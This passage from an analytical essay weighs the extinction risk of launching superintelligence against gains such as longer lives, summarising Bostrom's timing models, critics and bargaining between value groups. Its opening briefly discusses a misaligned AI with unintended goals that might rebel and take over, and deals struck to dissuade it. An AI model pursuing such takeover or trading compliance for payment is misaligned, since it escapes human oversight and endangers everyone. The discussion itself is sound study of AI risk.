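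Some researchers hope to make similar bargains possible with AI systems. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI that has goals we didn't intend and an even chance of taking over the universe. If its values are linear in resources, we would have to offer it more than half the universe to prevent a rebellion. If its utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which never exceeds 1, an offer of less than $400 is enough, even if it thinks there is only a 51% chance that we will pay. The offer fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four language models to behave as if they always had a written description of this attitude to risk in front of them. The two Gemma models learned it well, but the two Qwen models improved much less. The larger Gemma model was too cautious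 on every gamble near the break-even point, and all four models became more inclined to favour immediate rewards. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes finding out which of an AI's existing preferences take few resources to satisfy, and satisfying them.

### What can prevent a bargain

People with linear values may gain little from trade with each other, even if their values look similar. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of two people who both care about worship but have different gods. Neither wants anything that the other can provide with little sacrifice, and each would do better to trade with an environmentalist. The essay gives a rough guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear values as among people in general. If one person in a hundred is an altruist, altruists would make up about a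 tenth of the linear group. Others in the group might want ever more galaxies as collector's items. If an altruistic view controlled a tenth of the linear group's resources in the division above, it would get less than 10% of what it could have, however well the satiable group did.

People's values may also stop being satiable once their basic wants are met. The essay notes that a bargain made today could satisfy most people with few resources, but that very rich people would care mainly about whatever they still want more of, so a later bargain might require much more. People also won't necessarily spend their surplus on others. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which the essay estimates is only 6% of the income their wealth could produce.

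Threats are a more serious danger, especially to people who see no limit to how bad suffering can make the future. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he hands over resources. Someone who thinks there is a limit to how good the future can be, but not to how bad, might give up almost everything to avoid even a tiny chance of the worst future. Forethought concludes that if we can prevent such threats, trade could lead to a mostly-great future on all the views it considers except the linear ones.

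### A risk that nobody can take alone

People with satiable values can leave most gambles to people with linear values. If a venture has a 30% chance of failing, those with linear values can buy all of it and bear the loss themselves. They can't bear the loss alone if failure means extinction. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would face the risk from superintelligent AI like everyone else, whether or not she agreed to it.

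The authors argue that fairness therefore entitles her to a share of the benefits. They suggest a general *Risk Compensation Principle*, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks others impose on them, particularly when nobody could compensate them after the harm. But if the harm is extinction, she can receive her share only if the gamble succeeds, which limits how much risk the share can make up for.

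Suppose the satiable group now controls resources equal to the present world's, which it values at 0.8, and the linear group proposes a gamble that would make humanity a million times richer. With an extinction risk of r, the satiable group should agree only if its promised share s satisfies (1 − r) × s/(s + 0.25) ≥ 0.8.

| Risk of extinction | Smallest share that would win the satiable group's agreement |
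|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 present worlds |
| 10% | 2 |
| 15% | 4 |
| 19% | 20 |
| 19.9% | 200 |
| 20% or more | no share is enough |

The linear group can win the satiable group's agreement to a 15% risk of extinction by offering it four millionths of the prize, but at a 20% risk even the whole prize would not be enough. The satiable group would accept less risk if it were already rich. If it started with ten times as many resources, it would refuse any risk above 2.4%, whatever the offer. The linear group could provide some benefits before the gamble, since extinction would not take away good years that people had already enjoyed, but those benefits would have to come from the present world's resources.

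Trade can work much better in the other direction. Suppose both groups expect a future with the resources of a million present worlds, with a 5% risk of extinction before then. The satiable group will receive a tenth of these resources and the linear group the rest. A safety measure would cut the risk to 1% but waste a tenth of the resources. If each group lost a tenth of its share, the linear group would refuse, because its expected holding would fall from 855,000 worlds to about 802,000. But if the satiable group reduced its share from 100,000 worlds to 36,000, the linear group would expect slightly more than before. The satiable group would still have almost everything it wanted, and its chance of surviving to enjoy it would rise from 95% to 99%.

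This bargain is only possible if people with satiable values have an enforceable claim to part of the future before anyone takes the risk. The girl in Azerbaijan has no such claim today. If she had one, she might be able to trade even a small part of it for some safety.

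## 2026: Longer lives as the payoff

Most people alive today, including the girl in Azerbaijan, will die long before anyone could settle another galaxy. But they might gain a great deal from advanced AI if it led to treatments that stop ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much extinction risk this benefit would justify if we count only the interests of people who already exist. Philosophers call this a *person-affecting* perspective. It leaves out the vast future populations of his "Astronomical Waste". The main payoff becomes longer lives, which also justified much larger risks than wealth did in Jones's models.

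Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human abilities, though Bostrom gives no exact definition. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses the surgery will die of the disease.

### From 40 years to 1,400

Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. He assumes that superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who always faced that risk would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

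(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x must be below 97.1%. This is the basic gamble with a linear value function and a prize 35 times as good as the present. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

### How much a very long life is worth

Bostrom concedes that most people probably don't value years of life linearly, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He therefore also uses a CRRA function with γ = 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics, which makes the value of T more years proportional to T^0.74. This function is concave but has no upper bound.

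The next table applies several value functions to the choice between launching now and never launching. The linear figure of 97.1% is Bostrom's, and the rest are illustrations.

| Value of T more years | Acceptable risk for 1,400 years | Limit as life gets longer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: T | 97.1% | 100% |
| CRRA, γ = 0.26: T^0.74 | 92.8% | 100% |
| Bounded: T/(T + 134) | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| Bounded: T/(T + 40) | 48.6% | 50% |
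| Linear, discounted at 3% a year | 44.2% | 45.5% |

Bostrom's curve explains why someone with 40 years left would refuse a coin flip between death and 80 more years, but it implies that they should accept one between death and 103. If T remaining years are instead valued at T/(T + 40), 40 years already have half the maximum value, so no length of life could justify an even chance of death.

The estimates of γ do not support a ceiling that low, since T/(T + 40) is much more curved over the first few decades than those estimates suggest. But they don't rule out a higher ceiling. The function T/(T + 134) has the same relative curvature as Bostrom's at 20 years, yet under it no lifespan, however long, would justify a risk above 77%.

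Discounting also limits how much a long life can be worth. At 3% a year, even an endless life is worth only 1/0.03, or 33.3, undiscounted years. A person with a 2.5% yearly risk of death has 1/(0.025 + 0.03) = 18.2 discounted years, which is 55% of that maximum. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.07% raises the total to 32.6. The 44% in the table is 1 − 18.2/32.6.

This limit does not mean that people get tired of living. Someone who discounts at 3% will want another decade of life as much in a thousand years as they do today, while someone who values their whole life by a bounded function will not. Discounting also puts no limit on the value of a better life. If life after superintelligence were ten times as good as it is now, the acceptable risk with a 3% discount rate would be 94%.

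### Waiting for a safer launch

We could also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. In Bostrom's timing model, people continue to die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year until the launch, and at m₁ = 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The risk of extinction at launch starts at p and falls at a rate of r a year. If the launch happens after t years, life expectancy is

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p × e^(−rt))/m₁

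The first term is the average time that people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until then, the chance that the launch succeeds and the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is 18.6%. A planner who starts with a 50% risk should therefore wait 9.4 years, one who starts with a 20% risk should wait eight months, and one who starts with a 5% risk should launch at once. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, and even a planner who starts with a 50% risk should launch at once because the added safety would not justify the lives lost by waiting. If it cuts the risk by 50% a year, the threshold is 3.4%, but the risk falls from 50% to that level in 3.9 years.

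In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that if Bostrom had chosen a lifespan of a billion years instead of 1,400, an immediate launch would be optimal in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that his number was somewhat arbitrary, but replied that discounting and diminishing returns prevent this result. The result doesn't follow even without them. With a 50% risk and 10% progress, a billion-year lifespan shortens the optimal wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. People who survive the wait can still get the longer life, so extending it raises the value of launching now and launching later by almost the same proportion.

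For the same reason, further increases in quality of life soon stop changing the result. The table shows the best length of time to wait for the same risk and rate of progress, with a 3% discount rate. The last row follows from Bostrom's formula.

| Quality of life after a successful launch | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Same as now | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 4.1 years |
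| Without limit | 3.6 years |

Once the prize is good enough, the planner cares almost entirely about the chance of reaching it. Death and discounting together reduce the value of a later launch by about 5.5% a year, so waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of safety work raises the chance of success by a greater proportion than that. In this case, it does so until the risk falls to 34%, and no improvement in the prize can justify launching before then.

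A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait. If life after the launch is no better than it is now, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5, because the extra centuries count for less. If it is twice as good, the same change shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

Bostrom then combines a 3% discount rate, a life twice as good and a γ of 0.26. The table shows how long it is best to wait before launch for several starting risks, with the risk remaining at launch in brackets.

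| Yearly fall in risk | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none (20%) | none (50%) | never launch | never launch |
| 0.1% | 3 days (20%) | 1.9 years (49.9%) | 123 years (70.8%) | 294 years (70.8%) |
| 1% | 4 days (20%) | 4.4 years (47.9%) | 31.7 years (58.1%) | 46.3 years (59.6%) |
| 10% | 1.1 years (17.9%) | 8.4 years (20.6%) | 12.5 years (21.4%) | 14.1 years (21.6%) |
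| 50% | 2.3 years (4.1%) | 3.6 years (4.2%) | 4.2 years (4.2%) | 4.5 years (4.2%) |
| 90% | 1.2 years (1.3%) | 1.6 years (1.3%) | 1.8 years (1.3%) | 1.9 years (1.3%) |

The waits of a few days are an artifact of the CRRA function. It is infinitely steep at zero, so the first few days of remaining life are worth having no matter how much is lost by waiting.

The waits are usually short, but the risks at launch are often high. A planner who starts with a 50% risk will launch with at least a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, unless safety research cuts the risk by much more than 10% a year.

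### Curvature before or after averaging

Curvature makes a modest difference in these results. With a 50% starting risk and 10% progress, setting γ to 0.26 lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. Bostrom also tries an exponential function with a ceiling, which gives a wait of 7.4 years. But the ceiling is about 250 discounted years of life at present quality, and the best outcome in the model is worth less than a quarter of that, so the function is still close to linear over the model's range of outcomes.

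A lower ceiling can matter much more, depending on when we apply the curve. Bostrom first calculates the discounted, quality-adjusted years that the average person can expect, allowing for ordinary deaths, and then applies the curve to that average. If we do this with T/(T + 40) in the version without discounting or better lives, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 31. More than half of people now alive would die in that time, but the survivors' long lives would keep the value of the average close to the ceiling.

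If we apply the same curve to each person's own lifespan before averaging, the best wait is only about 11 years. A person with satiable values would lose as much from a heart attack during the wait as from a failed launch on the same day, so they have no special reason to avoid the launch. Bostrom's method therefore better suits a planner who thinks it worse for everyone to die together than for each person to face the same risk separately.

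### Hurrying, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, when they can study the system itself before releasing it. In one of his scenarios, developers take five years to build the system, and the risk falls by 10% a year during that time. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for another five years, and 2% after that.

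Bostrom sums up the approach of building the system quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With the same discounting and curvature as before, the best pause once the system is ready is about four months for an initial risk of 20%, 1.3 years for 50% and 4.5 years for 95%. If the initial risk is 50% and the planner can also speed up development, it is best to build the system sooner, pause, and still launch 11 months before it would otherwise have been ready.

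He also considers safety tests, which more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. The planner can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. In his eight scenarios, the tests raise expected utility by at most 3.6%, partly because he assumes they are infrequent and not very sensitive.

Bostrom warns that a real pause could do harm if it pushed development into secret or military projects, or became permanent. He says his models do not support any particular policy.

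Several readers objected that people might get longer lives in other ways, such as ordinary medical research or cryonics, which preserves the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer. These alternatives lower the acceptable risk in the simple model, just as a chance of reaching the large future safely did in the earlier gamble. If the average person had a 20% chance of living 1,400 years without superintelligence, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 78% on the linear function, and from 49% to 39% on T/(T + 40).

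### The old and the young

The average covers people in very different situations. Someone who is old or ill has less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. The next table shows the simple model's results for people with different numbers of years left.

| Years left without superintelligence | Linear: T | Bounded: T/(T + 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 88.6% |
| 40 | 97.1% | 48.6% |
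| 70 | 95.0% | 34.5% |

If years of life have linear value, nearly everyone should accept a very high risk, almost regardless of age. If they have satiable value, a 60% risk is attractive to many old people but terrible for most children.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are poor, sick or close to death have the least to lose and the most to gain. He notes that this could change on what he calls the *full cup* view, which holds that it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. The young would then be the worst off, because they might never reach 70. They would gain little from extra centuries except a better quality of life, so the best launch date would be much later.

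He rejects this view because old age now often brings illness, pain and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year to spend the rest of it in excellent health. This is good evidence against the idea that life loses its value at 70. But it doesn't show that the value of more life never levels off, because people can value their eighty-first year highly and their thousandth much less.

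### Fates worse than death

Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case we could accept an even higher probability of building one. A reader replied that survivors might end up in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years in misery, and that a year of misery is as bad as the first extra year of present life is good. With the linear function, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls only from 97% to 95%. If the value of good years follows T/(T + 40) and the badness of miserable years has no limit, the highest acceptable risk falls from 49% to 12%.

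### People who do not exist yet

Many critics objected that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. Oliver Habryka argued in a comment that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, objected that people alive today want more than years of good life for themselves, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end.

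Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view or have delegates in a moral parliament. His simple model therefore shows that a launch can raise life expectancy despite a very high risk, but it does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also argued that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to all possible future people.

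He wrote in the paper that concern for children and other younger relatives favours waiting, while concern for parents and grandparents favours an earlier launch, so the two may roughly cancel out. The comparison covers only relatives who are already alive. It excludes people's wish for humanity to continue, which he left for a possible later analysis.

We can add this wish to the simple model. Let F be the value that a person places on humanity's survival after their own death, and assume that humanity will survive if nobody launches superintelligence. If v is the value of the person's own remaining life, then

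acceptable risk = [v(1,400) − v(40)] / [v(1,400) + F]

Suppose they care as much about humanity's survival as about the 40 years they have left. On the linear function, F is then 40 and the acceptable risk is still 94%. On T/(T + 40), F is 0.5 and the acceptable risk falls from 49% to 32%. A concern strong enough to make someone give their life for humanity may therefore do little to lower the risk they accept if they see no limit to the value of a longer life.

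One reader estimated how much a modest sacrifice for future generations would change the timing. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, waiting eight months maximises life expectancy at about 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that could wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,008 years. The longer wait would reduce the risk of extinction from about 19% to 6%. People who value their thousandth year of life much less than their tenth year should find this sacrifice easy to make.

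### Consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes similar objections about future generations, and argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before one that counts them. He worries that policymakers and the leaders of AI companies will treat it as a reason to hurry. He also predicts that most ordinary people, if asked, would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess rather than a survey result, and people might refuse because they have satiable values, but also because they are averse to risk or don't believe the offer.

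Häggström thinks we should not override such preferences, even for people's own good. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. Kulveit had complained that the surgery analogy leaves out what the patient wants, and Bostrom replied that we can analyse the tradeoffs to inform a decision without settling who should make it. He added that the real decision will probably come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

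Even a majority vote could be unfair to the young. If everyone valued their remaining years by T/(T + 40), anyone with fewer than 56 years left should vote for a launch with a 40% risk of extinction. Most adults would vote in favour, but most children would be better off without the launch and could not vote.
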